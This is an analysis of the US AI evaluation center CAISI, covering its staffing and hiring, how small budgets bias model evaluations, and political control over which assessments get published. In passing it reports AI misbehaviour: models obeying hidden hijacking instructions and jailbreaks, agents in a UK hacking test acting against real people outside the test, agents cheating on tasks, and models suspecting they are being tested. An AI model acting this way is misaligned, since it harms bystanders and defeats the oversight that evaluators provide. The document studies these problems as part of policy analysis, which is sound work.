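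The government has several ways around its ordinary hiring and pay rules. Special senior scientific posts and what the law calls the excepted service can allow pay above the GS-15 ceiling. Direct-hire authority speeds up hiring by letting an agency skip most of the usual competition for a job, but it doesn't raise pay. It covers technical AI roles through 2028, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute, which is close to the Trump administration, also argues that agencies hesitate to hire because firing career staff is difficult. FedScoop reported that the sponsors of the AI Talent Act, a bill to improve federal recruitment, blame recruitment problems on companies' higher pay and faster hiring.

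CAISI can also borrow staff. Another agency can lend an employee and keep paying the salary, an arrangement called a non-reimbursable detail. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, CAISI can temporarily take people from universities and nonprofits, but not from commercial AI developers. IFP calls such measures piecemeal and doubts that they could staff even the limited center. Borrowed experts also eventually return to their employers, often just after they have learned how the tests work.

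Kratsios suggested "tours of duty", in which talented people work in government for a limited time. This could work well for people who wouldn't accept a federal salary for a whole career. But an evaluator who expects to return to industry may soon want a job at a company whose model they are testing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) considers a more urgent version of this idea, bringing outside experts into government during a crisis. It sorts the experts into eight groups, including one for model evaluation and adversarial testing, so that agencies can work out in advance which skills they lack.

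Congress has considered a special hiring power for CAISI. H.R. 9363 would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year. It would also let the commerce secretary hire "critical technical experts" outside the normal rules on appointments and pay, and their pay could be as high as the vice president's salary. But the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) limits the number of these experts to 15.

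How much the limit of 15 experts matters depends on the size of the center. Fifteen experts would be almost half of a staff of 33, but about 8% of a staff of 185. The limit applies to appointments "under this subsection", and the same subsection contains the secretary's general power to hire employees for the center, so a strict reader could apply the limit to ordinary staff too, though the drafters can hardly have meant that. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) treated it as a limit on experts only. The bill's sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number.

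### How many people CAISI has

NIST's budget request gives no headcount for CAISI. It lists 93 posts, equal to 82 full-time employees, for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, including CAISI. If posts were split in proportion to funding, CAISI's $11 million base would account for about 18 of them. IFP's model gives 22 on the appropriation alone and 33 with the loan. The best available estimate is therefore about 20 to 35 people, not counting anyone on loan from another agency. Transformer's report that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff in July 2026 doesn't narrow the range much.

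Each departure matters more on a team that small. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead CAISI, after four days. Chris Fall was leading the center by July. In October, Reuters reported that officials from the center were to move to the White House. If CAISI has 25 people, it would lose 8% of its staff if two left, and those two could be the only ones who know how to run a particular kind of test.

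### What outsiders can supply

NIST expects outsiders to do much of the work. It budgeted about $5.1 million of the $16 million increase for research contracts and other services from outside the government, almost exactly what it budgeted for the new staff's pay and benefits. IFP, by contrast, allows about 8.5% of the total budget for contracts and grants.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released on October 28, 2026, shows how outside help can work. Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for government and industry, developed it with CAISI under a cooperative research agreement announced in February 2025. Such agreements let a federal laboratory give a partner staff, equipment and knowledge, but not money. The government chose chemistry and contributed its understanding of the risks, while Scale brought the experience and capacity to build the tests.

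DualChem is a chemistry benchmark with 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules. Most earlier chemistry benchmarks asked for something plainly harmful, which a model can learn to refuse. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, since a chemist might need the answer for a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark and kept the questions private.

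The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. The results on safeguards were more worrying, because models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

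Scale says it wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The benchmark can help with that, but it can't measure uplift by itself because it tests the model, not the people using it.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could "easily" build more benchmarks like DualChem in any field the government cares about. DualChem took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership to publication. Later benchmarks may well be quicker, now that the two sides have worked together. But each would still need people at CAISI who know the field well enough to choose the right danger to test for and recognize a bad question. Fenkell also said that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

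A contractor can write questions, supply computing and run tests, but it can't use classified intelligence about a foreign weapons program unless the government clears its staff. A developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model also hasn't agreed to share it with CAISI's contractors. Scale has private customers, so someone without a commercial interest needs to check that a test is fair before officials rely on it. CAISI needs its own technical staff for this work, and they are the hardest people for it to hire.

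## How a shortage of money changes the results

An evaluator that runs short of money can still give every model a score if it sets fewer tasks, allows fewer attempts or spends less staff time on each model. Some of these savings only make the score less precise, but others bias it, usually by making the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

### Fewer tasks

The sampling error in a benchmark score depends on the number of tasks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, then:

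standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 70 tasks and about 11 with 20. When an evaluator compares two models, both scores contain error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, or about 8.5 points with 70 tasks and 16 with 20. By the usual 95% standard, a difference has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, so two models tested on 70 tasks would have to score about 17 points apart. An evaluator could easily miss a true 10-point difference, and would need about 390 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Giving both models the same tasks helps somewhat, because the evaluator can then compare them task by task.

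Evaluations often use the fewest tasks to test the most dangerous abilities. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks, only eight of them at expert level. With eight tasks, the standard error at a 50% success rate is about 18 percentage points.

Using more tasks makes a score more precise. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the model solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking puzzles in one benchmark, with a standard error of 2.9 points, as the formula predicts. That is precise enough to show that GLM-5.2 is well behind GPT-5.5, which solved 70.5%, but not to separate GPT-5.5 from Claude Mythos Preview, which solved 65.6%. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the puzzles and estimated its full score with item response theory, which puts model ability and task difficulty on one scale.

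The formula also holds only if the tasks are independent. Suppose the 70 tasks are 14 groups of five similar ones, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, the same as with about 23 independent tasks, and the standard error rises from 6 points to about 10. It's cheaper to write five versions of one task than five different tasks, so an evaluator with little money may have a long benchmark that provides much less information than the same number of independent tasks would.

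Another of CAISI's hacking benchmarks has 41 tasks, all about flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The models' scores on it have standard errors of only about one point, but they are weak evidence of how well a model would attack a bank's network.

### Fewer attempts

A model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat tasks. How much this helps depends on the model, and real models fall between two extremes. If a model always solves half of the 70 tasks and never solves the others, five attempts at each add nothing, and the standard error stays at 6 points. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, five attempts at each are as good as 350 separate tasks, and the standard error falls below 3 points.

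Repeated attempts matter most when success is rare. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. An evaluator would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Five failures are therefore poor evidence that a model can't do something, especially if an attacker could let it keep trying for hours.

The same problem affects safeguard tests. CAISI's safeguard test for hacking uses 30 malicious requests. By the same 95% standard, a model that refused all 30 might still comply with almost one in ten similar requests.

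Evaluators can save some money without making their results worse. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced free software that ends repeated testing once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, including ones for mathematics and science, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It requires more data when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, because the test may be meant to detect a single rare success. Most of the runs it cut were unnecessary in the original plan, so a center that already runs very few attempts would save less.

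### Less computing per attempt

Evaluators pay for the tokens an agent uses, so a tight budget encourages them to set a low token limit for each attempt. UK AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, showed how much this limit can affect the result.

The institute raised the limit step by step and measured how performance changed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe the full design in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in areas other than hacking. Each model made five attempts per task with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five without. When an attempt grew too long to hold in memory, the model summarized its earlier work and continued.

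They also used results from two sets of hacking tests. In the first, ten models tried 71 puzzles with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In the second, five models used up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Outside hacking, the gains over the usual published limits varied greatly:

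| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

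The published margins of error on the two large gains are nearly as big as the gains, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks. More computing can still matter on the two software benchmarks, despite their small gains. Their usual limits were already high, and the briefing reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. HealthBench is the real exception to the benefit from more computing. That benefit seems to be greatest when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes.

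The most striking results were in hacking, where an attacker can usually check whether an attack worked. All ten models were still improving on the puzzles at 50 million tokens. The institute also estimated each model's time horizon, which here means how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

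A low token limit affects some tasks and models more than others. The tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, and across the past year's releases, measured hacking ability rose about 60% faster at the higher limit than at the lower one. An evaluator that can afford only a low limit may therefore underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

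UK AISI warned that scores from tests run on small budgets can lead officials to underestimate risk, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted the same point for readers who follow regulation. An earlier UK AISI post, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase could cross a threshold at which a developer or government has to act.

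The largest figures may be overstated. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of the model's answers was right, even when the model couldn't tell which one. On most benchmarks outside hacking, scores fell when they counted only the first or last answer. A low token limit may also have little effect on how models rank. When UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, each open model still matched the same closed one after the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

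It's also hard to tell whether CAISI's own token limits are too low, because CAISI gives little weight to text the model rereads, so 500,000 weighted tokens can cover about 10 million in total. Scores at several limits would answer the question better than a score at one.

### Running the model is often the cheap part

More computing is probably not what an underfunded center needs most, given how little test runs have cost. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 in its simulated networks. Its earlier tests with the security company Irregular, which had a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60.

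Five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500 at $10 per attempt. Ten runs of The Last Ones at $85 each would add $850. The total of $4,350 is about half the weekly cost of one CAISI employee, estimated at $454,000 a year. Someone also has to write the tasks, build the simulated networks and read the transcripts, and this work will often cost far more than the computing.

Computing is cheap for the tests that evaluators already run in large numbers, but it may not stay cheap for the hardest ones. In one software benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing programs. At UK AISI's price, that would be $850 per attempt, and five attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost $212,500. Under IFP's model, a $10 million center would have roughly $700,000 a year for computing. CAISI could test three models this way and would have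 almost no computing money left for other work.

### Weaker elicitation and older tests

Elicitation mostly takes skilled people's time. IFP describes evaluators trying different software setups around a model and reading hundreds of pages of its reasoning to find out whether the model failed or the question was faulty. An evaluator with too few people will tend to accept the first setup that works.

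The choice of setup can matter as much as the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points across five benchmarks. They also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with the short attempts. No single setup would have got the best results from every model, so evaluators have to experiment to find what works for each one.

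Tests also have to be replaced as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons on software tasks. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This made its estimates more precise, but by March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the benchmark as nearly saturated. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

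An evaluator that can't afford new tasks may therefore fail to see that one model is much stronger than another. This is further evidence against IFP's assumption about how long tests last. Long tasks are also expensive to build, partly because people have to do them first. Timing three experts on a 20-hour task takes 60 hours of paid work. Cotra, who works at METR, noted that the times for long tasks are more often guesses.

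Leaked tasks inflate capability scores, which can make a model look more dangerous, but in a safeguard test they make it look safer. If the developer has seen the test requests, the model may have learned to refuse those and few others. Writing new private tasks helps with both problems, but a center with few staff will be slow to write them.

### Missing subjects and late reports

A center can also save money by leaving out whole subjects. IFP's limited version of CAISI would keep the core tests for hacking, for chemical and biological weapons, and for propaganda and backdoors in Chinese models. It could not add AI incidents to industry's emergency standards or help companies protect their AI from theft. CAISI's $10 million is less than half the budget of even that version, so some of the core tests will probably be shallow or missing.

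Shallow coverage is easy to miss in a report. CAISI's automated search for new ways to hijack GLM-5.2 covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack. That is a reasonable start, but readers may take the result as a finding about hijacking in general. Omitting a subject entirely is worse, because officials may take the omission to mean that nobody found a problem.

A team with too few people also has to evaluate models one after another. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 in 22 days. If the same team had received a second model on the same day and spent another 22 days testing it after the first, it would have finished on day 44, two weeks after the end of the voluntary 30-day review period for new American models. The second result might be accurate but come too late to affect the release.

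More money doesn't prevent every delay. UK AISI has a much larger staff, but it paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after reporting in August 2026 that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the test. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most of its testing could resume, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of the agents. Such precautions add to the costs of any center that tests dangerous abilities, and even a small center can't safely skip them.

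### Why a sound result takes more skill each year

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that time horizons at a 50% success rate were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace, the tasks needed to find a model's limit would be about ten times longer after a year. If token use keeps rising in proportion to the time people take on a task, each attempt would need about ten times as many tokens. Cheaper tokens could offset much of the added cost, but they won't reduce the hours experts spend designing the tasks and timing people on them.

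METR also added more open-ended tasks, which software can't score by checking for a correct answer. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A short-staffed center therefore can't yet leave the design of evaluations to the models it tests.

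Even interpreting a time horizon takes some statistical skill. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An official who saw only that both were tenfold increases would think the progress was equal.

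Some models also suspect they are being tested, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) documents. Evaluators then have to work out whether these models would still behave well outside the test.

### What money can and can't fix

With enough money and time to hire, a center can write more tasks, repeat them, raise token limits and cover more subjects. The most urgent errors to fix are those that make a model look safer than it is. Low token limits, too few attempts and weak elicitation all make a model look less capable than it is. In a safeguard test, an evaluator who gives up early makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

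Combining many tests tends to reduce sampling error, because that error can go in either direction, but it doesn't reduce errors that all go in the same direction. A center that ran ten benchmarks with the same low token limit could get a very precise average that was still too low.

Some errors exaggerate the danger instead. Leaked answers and cheating by agents can raise capability scores. UK AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. More money could help make these tests more realistic. The two kinds of error are unlikely to cancel out.

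Even a well-funded evaluator's capability result is only a minimum, because users may later find methods that nobody tried in testing. Nor can an evaluator use its funding to make a company hand over an unreleased model. Even UK AISI didn't find the ceiling on its hacking puzzles. It is now trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which would help poorer evaluators most. Until that works, a center that can't afford a higher token limit can at least publish the limit it used and state whether scores were still rising when the tokens ran out.

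## What political control does to testing and publication

Congress gave CAISI $10 million a year in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. During those years the center lost three directors, took on new tasks, had to stop publishing model assessments for at least several weeks, and began to answer informally to the White House. Officials can therefore change what an evaluator does without changing its funding, by choosing who leads it, what it works on, which results it publishes and who gives it orders.

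### Appointments

Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. Other staff have left since, but there is little evidence of how many. An Associated Press story that ABC News carried on November 8, 2026, mentions that the center "has experienced departures" but gives no numbers or dates.

The removal of Collin Burns after four days in April 2026 is much better documented. Transformer attributed it partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, his former employer. Earlier in the year the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

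A former Anthropic researcher running CAISI would be judging the models of Anthropic and its rivals, which is a legitimate reason to hesitate over the appointment. Governments usually handle such conflicts of interest by keeping the official out of decisions about the former employer. Most people with the skills to run CAISI have worked for one of a handful of AI companies, and some of them won't apply if a past job at a company out of favor can end an appointment in four days.

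Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary that public reports indicated the White House had ousted both men. The evidence that Fall was ousted is weak. Khanna writes elsewhere in the letter that Fall resigned, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official indicated everyone had understood the appointment as interim from the start.

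Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head of CAISI since then. In July, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later there was still none, and the vacancy had lasted longer than Fall's time in the job. An acting director who also runs an agency can keep tests going and approve reports. But it's harder for him to resist an instruction from his superiors or to recruit scarce specialists, who will want to know who they would be working for.

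### Mandate

In June 2025, the commerce secretary gave CAISI a list of tasks that emphasized "demonstrable risks" and adversaries' systems. A month later, America's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study how closely leading Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

CAISI published findings on censorship in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. In August 2026, Khanna wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 supports his claim, because it covers general capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards but has no section on censorship. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI dropped the tests or ran them and didn't publish the results. Either way, the instruction in the president's own policy program did not guarantee that the public would see the findings, because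 it applies only "as appropriate."

Officials can also shrink an institution's mandate without changing its list of tasks, by giving its work to others. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 assigned a classified process for testing models' hacking ability to the Treasury and two security agencies. Some officials believed this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report.

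### What CAISI published after the June order

The Journal's June 9 report is also the main source for the publication halt. Citing unnamed people, it said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. CAISI published a model assessment on May 1, before the order, and did not publish another until July 17.

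These are the assessments of individual models that CAISI has published since September 2025:

| Model | Developer | Published |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | September 30, 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | after November 6, 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 1, 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 17, 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI | July 23, 2026 |
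| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | after August 14, 2026 |

CAISI published three assessments in the eight months before the order and three after it, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. A CAISI page still showed GLM-5.2 as the latest assessment that month, but NIST's list of the center's posts has two later assessments. The list also includes the draft guidance on uplift studies, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, which CAISI issued under its new name.

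All six assessments are of Chinese models, but this imbalance began before the order, so it doesn't show that the halt applied only to American models. NIST's list has no report devoted to an American model since the renaming of June 2025. The list is incomplete (it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation), but an official assessment of a leading American model would have been hard to miss.

The order therefore can't have cut off a regular supply of reports on American models, because there had been none for at least a year. Nobody outside the government can rule out that it blocked a particular report CAISI was about to release. The record would look the same whether officials exempted Chinese models from the start or paused everything and lifted the pause by mid-July. CAISI had published only a few of its evaluations, so most of its work was already out of public view before the order.

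Some results for American models did come out after June, as comparisons. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI's safeguard tests included GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus but not Mythos Preview. Readers therefore learned that Mythos Preview was the best of these models at building attacks, but not how well its safeguards would prevent that use. The omission may have an ordinary explanation, since CAISI tested safeguards as the general public gets them and Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

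The Kimi K3 report (CAISI, 2026) reveals less, because it gives American results as averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Those models reached step 28.5 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

### How correct results can mislead

Suppose that a share q of all tested models have a serious weakness. Officials publish a worrying result with probability b and a reassuring one with probability a. The share of published results that are worrying is then:

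q × b / (q × b + (1 − q) × a)

Suppose 30% of models have a serious weakness and every test report is accurate. If officials publish 20% of the worrying results and 80% of the reassuring ones, about 10% of the published reports will describe a serious weakness (0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56)). A reader who relies on those reports will think that one model in ten has a serious weakness, when the true figure is three in ten.

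In this example, 63% of the results that officials hold back are worrying. A reader who knew the publication rule could therefore learn something about a model when officials published no result for it. Without knowing the rule, the reader couldn't tell whether the model had failed, passed or never been tested.

CAISI's reports are visibly selected by country, though there is no evidence that anyone picks them by whether the news is good. A test of a Chinese model can be fair without a matching American report, but readers who want to compare the two countries get an uneven picture. CAISI chooses the tests in these reports to examine the Chinese model, so they would catch a weakness peculiar to American models only by chance. Suppose a government tested ten models from each country and found that three in each group obeyed instructions hidden in a document. If it published only the reports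 on Chinese models, readers would see three failures from Chinese models and none from American models.

Choosing which results to publish by subject can also favor a Chinese model. If CAISI found that GLM-5.2 repeats party propaganda and left that finding out of its report, the report makes the model look better than the full results would. Readers could judge these gaps more easily if CAISI listed every completed test with its model, date and subject, even if it withheld the scores.

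### The dispute over DeepSeek

CAISI's most contested report came out months before the halt, so the dispute was about its framing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It warned that censorship and security weaknesses might put developers, consumers and national security at risk.

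CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Its main numbers were:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average.
- Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them.
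- With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

In an October 2025 essay, Eric Hartford, a developer who retrains open-weight models, attacked the evaluation as politics presented as science. He argued that there was no evidence of spyware or backdoors in DeepSeek's models, and that the government was trying to frighten people away from open research. But CAISI did not allege either in its headline findings, and an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email can harm its user even if nobody planted the weakness.

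The comparisons are more open to criticism. Users can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, so a company learns less from DeepSeek's jailbreak rate than from the rate for a model that only the developer hosts. CAISI did include an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but an average across American models doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the country of origin and how much from DeepSeek's decision to release its weights. "Twelve times more likely" is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could mean failure rates of 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%, and a buyer might accept a model that fails 12% of the time.

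CAISI's cost claim compares DeepSeek's best model with the one American model that was cheaper for similar performance. In CAISI's defense, a buyer who needs a certain level of performance would look for that model. But a buyer running DeepSeek on its own computers would face different costs.

The announcement oddly listed adoption among DeepSeek's shortcomings, since having few users isn't a defect in a model. It also said that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models, which is a reason for an American government to worry but is weak evidence of the product's quality.

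CAISI's later reports are more neutral in tone. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 but also called Kimi the most capable model from any Chinese developer at its release. The GLM-5.2 report found that model more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. These findings show that CAISI does not publish only bad news about Chinese models. The September 2025 tests may well have been sound, and the ranking of the models probably was, but the report's title and Lutnick's comments turned a comparison of particular models into advice about foreign AI in general.

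### The case for secrecy

An official assessment of an unreleased American model can help an attacker by revealing what the model can do, which of its defenses are weakest and whether it is worth stealing. The Journal linked the June order to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

This argument would also explain why CAISI publishes reports on Chinese models and not American ones. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 and test it themselves, so they would learn little from a public report, while everyone else would learn about the risks. Only the developer and a few evaluators can test a closed model before release, so a report on it would give attackers information they couldn't get any other way. But officials might also publish only the reports on Chinese models to protect American companies from bad publicity, and the list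 of published reports can't show which motive matters more.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, accepted much of the security case in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He praised the National Security Agency's expertise and acknowledged the risk of adversaries stealing American technology, but he asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" because open findings help outside researchers and developers. He cited the DeepSeek evaluation, which he said helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

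Budd's compromise seems right for most results. Security is a strong reason to withhold working attacks, test questions and details of unrepaired weaknesses, but a weaker reason to withhold an overall judgment on a model that has been on sale for months. CAISI itself published hacking scores for Mythos Preview in July, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such scores are too dangerous to release.

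The administration has been just as secretive about its procedures. In August it finalized its voluntary framework for testing new models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had not released the text. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Developers need to know which office decides and how a company can appeal, and publishing that information would help hackers little. Whitford's *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (2026) had already described worries about transparency among technology companies and policy groups in July.

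Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described CAISI's May 5 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a sign of deeper government oversight. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation. Removing the section doesn't end the agreements, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check what the parties promised.

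On August 3, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to six senior officials after the government had restricted access to two Anthropic models. They asked for the standards officials use to judge a model, the role of CAISI and each other agency, and the chance for outside experts to help set benchmarks. They also asked how a company could present technical evidence against a restriction. They argued mainly that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may switch to a Chinese one. They allowed for a classified annex, so some of the answers could stay secret.

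Ten days later, Khanna wrote to Lutnick, asking him to explain the changes of director, the missing web page and the blocked reports, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Khanna and Budd both argued for publication mainly by pointing to Chinese models. Members of Congress have been less specific in demanding reports on American models, although only a government or an invited tester can find those models' weaknesses before release.

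### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, Reuters cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center about six months earlier, so White House involvement began around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

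In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change, but neither establishes that all three officials have moved.

An informal reporting line makes it hard for outsiders to find out who decides to cancel a test or cut a paragraph from a report. CAISI still formally answers to the commerce secretary through NIST, but Kratsios and Cairncross may also give it instructions. In October, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy across the government.

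There is still a good argument for the change. Sound test results are of little use if they don't reach the people who decide, and staff who work directly for Kratsios and Cairncross have a better chance of being heard. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the administration restricted them in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

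The Associated Press also reported the view that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The administration's $27 million request and Kratsios's backing for more resources fit this view, but both came before the planned move, so they show that CAISI already had support in the White House.

The objection is that the same officials would gain control over the results. Cairncross helped order the halt in June and would now supervise people whose reports he had stopped. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials would alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. A senior official who can act on a finding often has a stake in the result, so CAISI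 could become more influential but less independent.

### Documented losses and feared alterations

Leadership was clearly damaged. One director was gone after four days, the next after three months, and there was no permanent successor by November. Publication also suffered, though less than some accounts suggest. There was an 11-week gap between assessments, which began before the order. The censorship results are missing, and there may be reports on American models that nobody outside has seen. Staff have left, but without a count or a list of their specialties it's impossible to say which tests suffered.

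There is good evidence that testing continued. The Journal's sources expected it to go on inside the government, and two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it had. The Kimi K3 assessment is stronger evidence, because outsiders can read it and a center in complete disarray could hardly have produced it so quickly. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, and CAISI and UK AISI published their joint findings a week later. That was three days after the news of Fall's resignation and before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights.

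No public source identifies a score or conclusion that a political official changed. The closest case is the missing censorship results, but omitting a subject is different from falsifying a finding, and the reason for the omission is unknown.

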